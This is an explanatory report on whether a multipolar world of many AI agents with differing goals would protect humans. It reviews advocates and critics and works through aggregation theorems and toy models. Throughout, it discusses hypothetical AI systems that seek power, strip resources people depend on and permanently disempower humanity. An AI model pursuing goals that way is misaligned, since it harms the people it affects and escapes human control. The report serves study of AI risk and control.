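# Whether many AI agents with different goals would keep humans safe

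## The idea that many AIs would keep one another safe

Companies, governments and individuals are building many AI systems, which serve different people and purposes. Some writers on AI risk expect that if AI systems one day exceed human abilities, people would be safer with many systems pursuing different goals than with just one, because the many would offset or restrain one another. Critics answer that having many systems does little to protect people if none of them has any concern for humans.

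Such a world is usually called *multipolar*, meaning that several AI systems, or several groups that control them, hold power and none can dominate the rest. A town with five supermarkets of similar size, none able to drive out the others, is multipolar on a small scale, while a town with only one shop is *unipolar*.

Software that plans routes for a parcel firm's vans can illustrate the other terms. The planner is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its *goal*, or utility function, ranks outcomes by giving each one a number, which the agent tries to make large. Here the number might be parcels delivered per hour. If the planner finds a short cut through a quiet residential street, the noise there is a *side effect*, a change that an agent causes without aiming at it. If only parcels per hour count, a plan gets the same score whether the residents sleep or lie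 awake. This is *indifference* rather than hostility, since the planner would not go out of its way to make noise. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers or its principals intend, where a principal is the person or body on whose behalf the agent acts. A planner that avoids the street at night because the firm wants it to is aligned with the firm. But if the firm does not care about the residents' sleep, even a perfectly aligned planner will send the vans through.

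### Three claims that run together

The hope placed in a multipolar world contains at least three claims, and they need quite different things to be true.

*Cancellation* is the claim that opposed goals average out to something mild. For example, if one planner prefers the ring road and another the city centre, the traffic ends up spread over both. No agent has to notice or object to what another is doing. The protection would be purely statistical, and would depend on the goals pulling in opposite directions on the things that people care about.

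*Checking* is the claim that rivals restrain any agent that goes too far, much as a supermarket might report a competitor for selling bad meat. This requires deliberate action by an agent that detects the excess, has the power to stop it, and has its own reason to do so.

*Coverage* is the claim that, among many agents, some will care about people and will use their share of power on people's behalf. This depends on whether someone has made such agents, by skill or by luck, and whether those agents have enough power to affect the outcome.

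Writers often move from one of these arguments to another without saying so. The plainest wording of cancellation is in a student dissertation, Wu's (2022) *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, which considers AI systems that have different goals and only partial power, so that none can destroy or control the others. In the worst case, where no AI has any use for humans, Wu still thinks extinction is less likely than under a single AI, because the effects of the different systems "may cancel each other out". But Wu then describes checking, in which one AI might interfere because it calculates that human extinction would benefit its opponents more than itself. Wu adds that AIs busy with their rivals might leave humans alone for a while. Wu also describes a more hopeful case, an example of coverage, in which some AIs support human interests and people join forces with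 them. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Who has held the view

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, known for his early writing on nanotechnology, suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems", as institutions control other institutions. The idea reached a wide public with the founding of OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders asked whether a few systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They chose many independent systems, reasoning that competing systems would provide checks and balances on each other.

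OpenAI's launch statement of December 2015 put this idea in terms of liberty. It said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and, in the version now on the company's site (OpenAI, 2015), "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording was slightly more guarded. The press release that Conn (2015) reprinted that day in *OpenAI Announced* has the longer phrase "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same wording.

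*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) reproduces parts of an interview in which OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy why they favored having many AIs. Musk thought that "probably many is good". When Levy asked about a villain, Dr. Evil, getting hold of the technology, Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

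Altman's reply is that AIs would keep one another in check, much as people contain Dr. Evil. People can do this because most people are good, so the comparison holds only if most AIs, or at least the more powerful ones, are good too. The founders had a reason to expect this. If each AI is an extension of the person who uses it, then a population of AIs would be as decent as its users.

Alexander disputes that step. Asking who will use AI only makes sense if someone can, and he doubts that anyone could use AIs powerful enough to be frightening. He also worries that if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks, there would be hardly any time in which people "had" AIs at all. He grants that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if progress is slow and control is easy. Control seems the more important worry here, because a sudden jump might prevent a multipolar world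 from forming, whereas a failure of control could leave all the AIs in place but no longer under human direction.

*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of an online book about cooperation from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, argues that if many AIs coexist and can deal with others only by consent, "we need not worry about their goal structure". Philosophers have never agreed on what is good, so the chapter argues that nobody should count on writing the right values into one all-powerful machine. It proposes extending the framework that civilisation already has, in which each party gets what it wants by making requests of others. On this view, an agent that is small next to all the rest has an interest in upholding the rules that let it draw on their work. A drive to acquire resources or to stay in existence then does no harm, because the agent can satisfy it only through voluntary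 dealing. The chapter's model is the United States Constitution, which gives each official the least power the job requires and sets institutions against one another, aiming more to avoid tyranny than to reach any ideal.

The idea depends on demanding conditions. Agents must be unable to use force or steal, which requires computer security that holds against attackers of any intelligence, and machines with physical powers arranged so that they keep each other in check. Every entity must also remain much smaller than the rest of the world combined. If these conditions hold, much of the safety comes from the security measures, which would be worth having however many agents there were.

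In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) offer a version of this idea that relies less on rivalry itself. They expect advanced AI to grow like a city, with billions of people and perhaps trillions of agents, and argue that the main current alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will not scale that far. In that method, which they compare to a parent correcting a child, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. They propose *institutional alignment* instead, which relies on well-defined roles with rules attached, as a courtroom has a judge, an attorney and a jury whoever fills the seats. They write that "power must check power", and their proposal keeps humans in the loop. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and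 a court's AI might test an executive agency's risk assessments against constitutional standards.

In this scheme, governments deliberately give the auditing systems values such as transparency, equity and due process. That makes the proposal much more plausible than the Foresight one, but also less of an alternative to alignment, because someone still has to succeed in giving at least the auditing systems the right values. People also have to keep enough authority to act on what the audits find.

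Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, tend to start from a different fear, that of concentrated power. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, with one supremely powerful AI, and a "Plural" world, in which almost everybody has access to powerful AIs and safety comes partly from "the checks and balances of distributed capabilities". He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, so the burden of proof lies with those who would restrict access. In a November 2026 interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam says that competition among several closed laboratories already carries much less risk than a single laboratory would, and that open weights reduce the risk further. He would like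 the whole community to use their AIs to check one another's.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. His argument concerns people who might abuse AI as a tool, and the historical record is relevant there. It applies much less to agents that pursue goals no person gave them, which is the situation the critics have in mind.

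Other recent statements are shorter and treat rivalry itself as the safeguard. According to his host McBride's summary in *How we'll prevent an AI apocalypse*, the science writer Matt Ridley points out that the world is full of hostile agents, from computer viruses to coronaviruses, and that none takes over because they have to compete for the same resources. His advice is "Use an AI to catch an AI." But a coronavirus can kill millions of people without taking over anything, so the comparison supports the claim that no AI would take over, but not the claim that humans would be safe. Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, puts the chance of doom from AI at 10 per cent and believes that superintelligent networks could bring it below 0.01 per cent. Shapira reports in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that Kaplan's reason is that AIs in a network can check each other's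 work faster than humans can think. Speed would help the AIs check each other, but it does not determine what they check for.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that diverse groups of AI agents are more likely to make scientific breakthroughs than one superintelligent system. They draw on a theorem of Lu Hong and Scott Page, which implies that a group with varied methods can be expected to outperform a group of experts on a sufficiently hard problem. Their argument is about discovery and does not transfer easily to safety. The theorem concerns agents that search in different ways for a solution to one shared problem, while the hope that many AIs would keep one another safe concerns agents that disagree about what would count as a solution. Singer and Garzino Demo do observe that most alignment research imagines a single superintelligent system facing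 humanity. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, are also dissatisfied with that picture, and warn that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough once agents begin to collaborate.

### The rebuttal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that having a thousand AIs does not help if all of them care about "slightly different weird ends". They say a world of diverse AIs will go on containing happy, healthy, free people only if at least some of the AIs specifically want flourishing people to exist. In their view, keeping people around has to be the most efficient way for an AI or its descendants to get what they really want, and assurances from a young AI would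 not be enough.

For example, if a thousand parcel planners were each scored on something different, such as speed, fuel or tyre wear, they would disagree about nearly every route. But none would have a reason to keep a residential street quiet unless doing so happened to save fuel.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the cancellation and checking arguments by appealing to AIs' indifference to people. On coverage, they concede that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, making a great many might secure a tenth of the universe for humanity, provided the good ones struck a deal on its behalf. But they deny that anyone can make a good AI even a tenth of the time, because developers "grow" modern AI through training and do not choose its drives piece by piece. That is a claim about engineering, and evidence about how training turns out could in principle overturn it. In the short version of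 their rebuttal, they also say little about a possibility that defenders of checking will raise, which is that agents with no concern for people might restrain one another in ways that happen to protect people too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point without assuming that alignment will fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) defines the central risk as the permanent disempowerment of practically all humans, whether by one AI system or many, although discussions of AI catastrophe often picture a single system dominating the world. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have almost no say in what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world and humans constantly compete with one another. Carlsmith allows that rivalry matters somewhat, since an AI that seeks power in unintended ways may have to contend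 with other such AIs as well as with human opposition. But if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in this way, and they also drive most scientific and economic growth, he considers the human position tenuous.

The Foresight chapter offers a partial reply. It blames the treatment of animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and notes that humans, unlike animals, have the chance to set boundaries in advance with the intelligences they create. Both sides can therefore accept that the chimpanzee comparison describes what happens to a party outside the framework. They disagree about whether people could stay inside it once they were much weaker than the AIs.

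Whether a multipolar world will arise or last is a separate question. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) identify one strong reason it might arise, which is that the creators of any powerful system have an economic incentive to duplicate it and sell the copies.

The inquiry starts with whether different goals cancel out and what averaging does to them. It then covers what happens to things that no goal mentions, why agents with different goals want the same resources, and what protection rivals or property law might give humans. The last topics are how much difference a few caring agents would make, what competition does over time, and how today's AI agents behave when they interact.

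## What averaging goals does and does not cancel

People who say the extremes would average out may mean the agents' goals or the agents' effects on the world, and the arithmetic differs between the two. An *aggregate goal* is a weighted sum or average of the agents' goals. The *aggregate effect* is the total change their actions produce in the world.

Suppose two AI systems control the temperature of one building. With each degree of warming, one system's score rises by a point and the other's falls by a point. If we add the two goals, the total score is the same at 5 degrees as at 35. If we add the two effects, and the heater and cooler are equally strong, the rooms stay at their original temperature, which suits the people inside if it was 20 degrees. Both machines also use electricity, and that use adds up instead of cancelling.

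### Adding up the goals

The economist Harsanyi (1955) proved the standard result on combining goals, an aggregation theorem, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved it for human societies, but it applies to any agents that meet its conditions.

Each agent must rank lotteries as well as outcomes, for example a 30 per cent chance of one outcome and a 70 per cent chance of another. It must rank them by expected utility, which means multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An agent does this if it can compare any two lotteries, never prefers in a circle, does not reverse a preference when both sides gain the same chance of some third outcome, and has no preference so strong that a small enough probability cannot offset it. The aggregate ranking has to meet the same requirements. Finally,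 if every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregate must be indifferent too, a condition known as *Pareto indifference*. The aggregate goal U then has to take the form

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

where u1 to un are the agents' goals and w1 to wn are fixed weights. (The full formula also has a constant, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) use an example with two people to show why the aggregate value is a sum. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one arrangement, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get a coconut. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they want while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of the fruit they want in both arrangements, so both people are indifferent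 between them. By Pareto indifference, the two arrangements must then have equal aggregate value. If a coconut for each counts as zero, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the other two values.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists how stronger conditions restrict them. If the aggregate must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every agent does, no weight is negative. If it must also prefer a lottery that some agent prefers and no agent ranks lower, every weight is positive. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the weights still need not be equal, so the theorem leaves open how much each agent counts.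 Among rival AIs, the more powerful ones would presumably get larger weights.

Suppose every agent gives the same score to two futures that differ only in whether people survive. Each agent then contributes its weight times zero to the difference between the futures' total scores, so that difference is zero whatever the weights are and however many agents there are. The table shows this for three imaginary agents.

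| | Much steel, people alive | Much steel, people gone | Much computing, people alive | Much computing, people gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, equal weights | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Weights 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The weights determine whether the average favors steel or computing, but no choice of weights makes it favor futures with people over futures without them, or the reverse, because every goal being averaged assigns zero value to whether people exist. An agent that pursued this average would not be hostile to people, but it would give them up if keeping them meant a plan required even slightly more resources. The thousand AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine on the companion page to If Anyone Builds It are in this position if none of their odd goals involves people.

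According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), if individual preferences over a menu of options are diverse enough, some weighted combination of them can reproduce any consistent ranking of those options. A varied enough population of agents could therefore, in principle, average out to a goal that protects people, but only if at least one agent scores survival differently from extinction. In the table, the two steel columns are identical, and they would stay identical if a million more indifferent agents each added a row.

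A weighted sum of agents' goals can favor protecting people if it gives negative weight to a wish to harm them, but no weight can turn indifference to people into concern for them. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), which restates Harsanyi's theorem for AI agents that serve several principals, allows negative weights because it requires only Pareto indifference. If everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the aggregate can therefore prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants. If one agent wants people to flourish and an equally weighted agent wants them gone, the two goals sum to zero, and the aggregate does not care about people.

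### Ways around the theorem

Someone could reject Pareto indifference and put human survival into the aggregate even though no agent cares about it, much as a constitution might protect a minority that no faction would vote to protect. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* considers a similar move for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. It objects that an aggregate with a strong preference of its own will sometimes overrule everyone. For example, an aggregate might add 5 points if people are alive. If three equally weighted agents would each gain 0.01 points from a future without people, all three would prefer that future, but the aggregate would rank it lower.

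The post treats this as a defect because its agents are people and the aggregate is an AI meant to serve them. If humans lived among indifferent AIs, the rule's whole purpose would be to overrule the agents. But every agent would do better by its own standards without the rule, so someone who cares about people, or some other incentive, would have to keep it in force.

Real AI systems would probably break some of the theorem's other conditions, but this helps people less than one might expect. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto conditions still leave something close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief weaken the result more. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two agents differ in both their goals and the probabilities they assign to events, then in general no expected-utility aggregate can respect all the preferences they share.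 But if two plans differ only in whether people survive, an agent that places no value on survival will rank them equally, whatever probabilities it holds. If every agent is like this, any rule that respects unanimous indifference will also rank the plans equally, even where Harsanyi's formula does not hold.

Averaging reasonable goals can also produce something worse than either goal when they differ in patience. In an example from Pitis, an agent combines a goal of play with a goal of work. A day of play is worth 0.5 points, and each later day of play counts half as much as the one before. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each later day counts nine-tenths as much. Playing forever scores 1.00 and working forever scores 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow scores 3.20, so the agent plays today. It faces the same choice with the same numbers every day, so it ends up playing forever,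 which is the lowest-scoring of the three plans.

Agents that bargain may not act on a weighted sum of their goals. A commenter on the forum post describes two agents, one that wants 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants 90 per cent turned into staples. If each has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, both would rather toss a fair coin for the universe. An expected-utility aggregate can never rank a coin toss above both of its possible results, so it cannot represent a preference for the toss. Harsanyi's formula therefore doesn't describe the deal, but the universe still ends up as paperclips or staples.

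### Adding up the effects

Harsanyi remarks in a note that the mean of the agents' utilities gives the same ranking as their sum. But averaging the agents' effects is very different from adding them, because dividing by the number of agents makes the physical assumption that each new agent takes its power from those already there.

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Think of some quantity that people depend on, such as the level of a river, and measure it so that today's value is zero. Each agent pushes it up or down at random, as a by-product of whatever the agent is doing. Suppose first that the agents share a total power of 100 equally. A single agent moves the river by 100. With 100 agents, each has a power of 1, and chance rarely splits them exactly in half. A split of 55 against 45 is quite ordinary and leaves a net push of 10. With 10,000 agents,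 each has a power of 0.01 and the typical net push is only 1. ("Typical" here means the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

If people survive only while the river stays within 10 units of its present level, they die with one agent, have about a 68 per cent chance of surviving with 100, and are practically certain to survive with 10,000. Cancellation works very well in this case, and it seems to be the mechanism Wu has in mind.

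Now suppose that each new agent brings its own power of 1. The surplus on one side grows as the square root of the number of agents. It therefore shrinks as a share of the total while getting larger in absolute terms, and the river responds to the absolute size. The typical net push is 10 for 100 agents and 100 for 10,000, and the chance of survival falls from about 68 per cent to about 8 per cent. (Both percentages treat the net push as following a bell curve.)

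Finally, if every agent pushes in the same direction, nothing cancels under either assumption about power. This case better describes land use, because each agent's projects take up some ground, and waste heat, because every working machine gives it off.

| Number of agents | Random directions, total power 100 | Random directions, power 1 each | Same direction, total power 100 | Same direction, power 1 each |
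|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

### What cancellation needs

The case in which 10,000 agents are safe depends on four conditions, and each of them could easily fail.

To cancel, the pushes must go in opposite directions, but different goals are usually unrelated rather than opposed. Apart from changes of scale, a goal has only one exact opposite, while any number of other goals concern something else. The forum post on Harsanyi notes that almost all finite sets of utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It adds that even terrorists who hate a society's freedom care a little about something besides thwarting it.

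If each agent's goal concerned 5 features of the world picked at random from 1,000, about 97.5 per cent of pairs of agents would have no feature in common, so nothing in their goals would cancel. Real goals are not picked at random, and to the extent that developers train AI systems in similar ways, the systems are more likely to resemble one another than to be opposites.

Besides, an agent's goal often does little to determine the direction of its side effects. The parcel planners disagree about routes, but they all add van noise. Opposite effects are more plausible for something like the river, which one agent might drain for a building site while another releases water into it from a dam.

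The pushes must also be independent. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents with a total power of 100, if any two agents push the same way 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, the typical net push is about 32 instead of 1, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. Even 50.5 per cent agreement raises it to about 10. This matters because many of the systems may be copies, for the commercial reason that Critch and Krueger give, and copies of one system would be far from independent.

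Total power has to stay fixed or grow slowly. In the random case, the typical net push equals total power divided by the square root of the number of agents, so if the number of agents grows a hundredfold, total power can grow at most tenfold without increasing the net push. Copies that run on newly built hardware would probably break this limit. The net push also must not build up over time. If 10,000 agents leave a net push of 1 today and all keep the same projects, the river moves by 1 every day and leaves the safe range in under two weeks, unless rain or drainage brings it back.

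Finally, later pushes must be able to undo the harm. Suppose the 100 agents with a power of 1 act one after another, and people die as soon as the river leaves the range, even if later pushes bring it back. The river still has a 68 per cent chance of finishing inside the range, but only about a 37 per cent chance of staying inside it the whole way.

### Averages that do work

Averaging often reduces error. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and each is typically wrong by 50 kilograms in one direction or the other, the average of their guesses is typically wrong by only 5. This works because they are all looking at the same ox, so their guesses fall around its actual weight and the errors mostly cancel. If everyone guesses 30 kilograms too high, the average is also 30 kilograms too high. Agents with unrelated goals have no shared target, so there is no reason for the average of their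 goals to favor human survival.

Similar formulas combine goals and forecasts. Mongin and Pivato show that when individuals share probabilities but have different utilities, the analysis gives Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. When they share utilities but have different probabilities, it gives a weighted average of their probabilities. An average forecast of rain tomorrow can be closer to what happens than most of the forecasts in it, but an average of goals for steel and computing has no fact to get closer to.

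Diversified investment looks like a better comparison, since investors do not need to agree on a target. Someone who splits a fixed sum among 100 companies with independent risks faces a much narrower spread of results than someone who buys shares in just one. But diversification cannot improve the average return, and if all the companies are losing money, it makes a loss more certain.

The same thing happens to the river if the pushes are slightly lopsided. If total power stays at 100 but each agent pushes upwards with a probability of 60 per cent, the expected net push is 20, which is outside the range people can survive. With 100 agents, the river still stays within the range by luck about 15 per cent of the time. With 10,000 agents, the net push is almost always close to 20, and people have practically no chance of surviving.

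## What happens to things that no agent's goal mentions

Harsanyi's theorem implies that if no agent places any value on human survival, no average of their goals will give it any value either. That alone does not hurt anyone, just as people live safely with thermostats even though a thermostat's only goal is a set temperature. Indifference becomes dangerous when an agent can get more of what it wants by using up something that people need.

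The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014) on the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

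The word "often" matters, and Russell also uses it in slides that apply the point to human values. The parcel planner aims only to maximise parcels per hour. The colour of the vans doesn't affect its score, so it has no reason to repaint them. Speed does affect its score, and unless accidents slow deliveries, the highest-scoring plan has every van going as fast as it can. The goal mentions neither colour nor safety, but only safety conflicts with delivering more parcels per hour.

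### A limited budget with something left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of when such omissions do harm. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each. They give a robot a goal that covers only J of them (J < L), and the robot's score rises whenever one of those J attributes rises. The rest are *unmentioned attributes*. Every attribute, mentioned or not, has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so raising any attribute uses some up, and lowering any attribute frees some. The robot changes the world gradually and pushes its score as high as the resources allow.

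Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the world has settled and some unmentioned attribute, such as quiet streets, is still above its minimum.
2. The robot can then lower it slightly, which frees some of the budget.
3. The robot can spend what it has freed on an attribute that its goal covers, such as parcels delivered.
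4. Its score goes up, because it delivers more parcels and the score does not depend on quiet.
5. The robot could therefore still improve its score, so the world had not settled after all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. For example, suppose a unit of either of two attributes uses the same amount of a fixed budget, and people always value a unit of the first twice as much as a unit of the second. People would then choose to have none of the second.

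Their main example is a system that recommends content on a social media site. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and value the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by letting the squares of the four numbers add up to at most 100. Because the numbers are squared, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last.

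Suppose that none of the four can fall below 0, that A and B start at 1, and that C and D start at 7, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise A plus B. At first everyone benefits, and when all four attributes reach 5 the total is 20, the most the budget allows. Anyone who checked the results at this point would think the goal was a good one. But the system keeps going until A and B are 7.07 each and C and D are 0, which brings the total down to 14.14, lower than at the start.

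The total is about 29 per cent below its peak, but this figure can understate the harm, because adding up the attributes lets more revenue make up for less well-being. If D were breathable air, for example, no amount of A and B would compensate for its loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete goal can do unlimited harm. The main condition is that, for any level of human welfare, the set of possible worlds at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level. The other condition is that some attribute the goal doesn't mention has a very low minimum, so that life becomes terrible well before the attribute reaches it. If the compactness condition holds, then for any level of welfare, however low, a low enough minimum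 guarantees that fully optimising the incomplete goal eventually reduces welfare to that level or below. Without compactness, this isn't guaranteed, because a robot could fully optimise some incomplete goal while welfare kept returning to a tolerable level.

The two attributes that people always value at two to one fail the compactness test if the second can fall without limit, because a robot could then keep making people better off by giving up the second for more of the first. The condition rules out such fixed rates of exchange. It holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to welfare and to resource use, and if each further unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses. That seems true of many things people need, since a tenth loaf of bread matters less than the first.

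### Adding more agents

The model has one human and one robot, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. The extension to many agents below is this report's own reasoning, not a published proof, but it uses the same exchange as their first theorem.

Suppose the agents bargain with each other. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can improve it for one agent without making it worse for another. Capable agents would want to reach such an outcome, since otherwise one of them could gain without any other losing. Suppose also that each agent wants more of some attributes and is indifferent to the rest, and that all of them are indifferent to an attribute D. If D is above its minimum, the agents can lower it a little and use the freed resources for something that one of them wants. That agent gains and no other agent loses, so the outcome was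 not Pareto-optimal. So D is at its minimum in every Pareto-optimal outcome, however many agents there are and however they share power.

The table uses the budget from the social media example, with a minimum of 0, and starts with all four attributes at 5.

| Agents | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Some want A, some want B, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 9.94 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 11.04 |
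| Some want A, some want B, equal weights | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| The same, with 1,000 more such agents | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 |
| Some want A, some B, some C, equal weights | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 |

Variety helps people here. The total is higher when A and B have equal weight than when A dominates, and it rises again when some agents want C. But each new kind of agent protects only what it wants, and D stays at 0 in every case. Adding a thousand more agents that want A or B, in the same balance as before, does not change the result.

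Enough varied agents could eventually cover every feature, but only if the list of features is short. In the earlier example, each goal concerns 5 features picked at random from 1,000. On average, 100 agents would leave about 606 features uncovered and 1,000 agents would leave about 7, while 2,000 agents would probably cover them all. With a million features, 1,000 agents could cover at most 5,000. Coverage seems a better argument for diversity than cancellation, because it requires goals to be unrelated rather than opposed. But it also assumes that an agent whose goal concerns a feature wants more of it, not less.

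Differences in belief weaken Harsanyi's result, but they do not help D either. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that an AI serving principals with different beliefs has to shift priority toward those whose predictions turn out to be more accurate. If none of the principals wants D, this shift makes no difference to D.

Exactly opposed goals are an exception. If one agent wants A as high as possible, another wants it as low as possible, and neither wants anything else, then using up D to raise A helps the first and hurts the second. They could agree to leave D alone without passing up any shared benefit.

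Without a bargain, that exception disappears. As long as D is above its minimum, any agent that can turn some of it into what it wants, such as A, raises its own score by doing so, whatever its opponent thinks. Holding back may only leave more for a rival to take. Other agents might still object to a rival growing stronger, but they would not be trying to protect D.

### An agent that does not care about one region

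*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that is indifferent to one part of the world, such as the part where people live. The world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Each region gets a score based on its final state, except that the region the agent is indifferent to gets the same score whatever happens there. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total score.

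A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later generate more than that.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that if a cheap lunch in the indifferent region is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan extracts resources there. This result is weak because another equally good plan might leave the region alone. But if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every best plan extracts resources from the region. This also holds for an agent that cares slightly about the region, if the gain elsewhere exceeds anything it could lose there.

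They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit, 0 or 1, which permanently ruins it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside the region where people live. The bits inside that region do not affect its score.

Suppose people have arranged four bits in a pattern they like, the other region holds four 0s, and the agent starts with no energy. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two of the four 0s to flip the other two, so it scores 2. If it burns the people's four bits, it can flip all four 0s and score 4.

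The people fare little better if the agent also wants 1s in their region, because a goal about the region need not match what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent will then flip or burn nearly every 0 there, which destroys any pattern that needs 0s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that even if there is far more energy elsewhere, an agent could take that energy and the Earth's too. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible, citing estimates that a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, around 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

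In the model, other agents are part of the environment, and the agent can predict how they will respond. If taking resources from the people's region would provoke rivals into responses that made the agent lose more than it gained, its best plan would be to leave the region alone. The theorems do not show whether rivals would have any reason to respond that way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that real systems have limited computing power and may not find the plans a perfect optimiser would choose.

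### When unmentioned things survive

Optimising for a goal does not always harm what the goal leaves out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that optimising an imperfect measure more strongly does not necessarily reduce what people really want, because the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

The proofs assume, for instance, that an agent always wants more. If one agent is content with 5 units of A and another with 5 of B, the table's starting point satisfies both, and they have no reason to touch C or D. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this objection to Russell's remark, since extremes are less obviously likely when variables need only reach plausible values. But as its title suggests, an agent may also try to make its result as certain as possible, and it can nearly always add another backup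 or guard. Modest demands also add up, since a thousand agents that each want one ordinary warehouse could fill a valley.

Uncertainty may also restrain agents. The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the agent knows its environment perfectly. An agent that isn't sure what it will need later does have a reason not to destroy things. But its caution protects its own future options, so it might preserve a forest or cut it down and stockpile the timber.

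Some things survive because no agent gains by changing them, like the colour of the vans. Others survive because converting them would take more resources than it would yield, although better technology could change that. It is harder to expect human survival for either reason, because people and their farms use land, water and energy that other projects could use.

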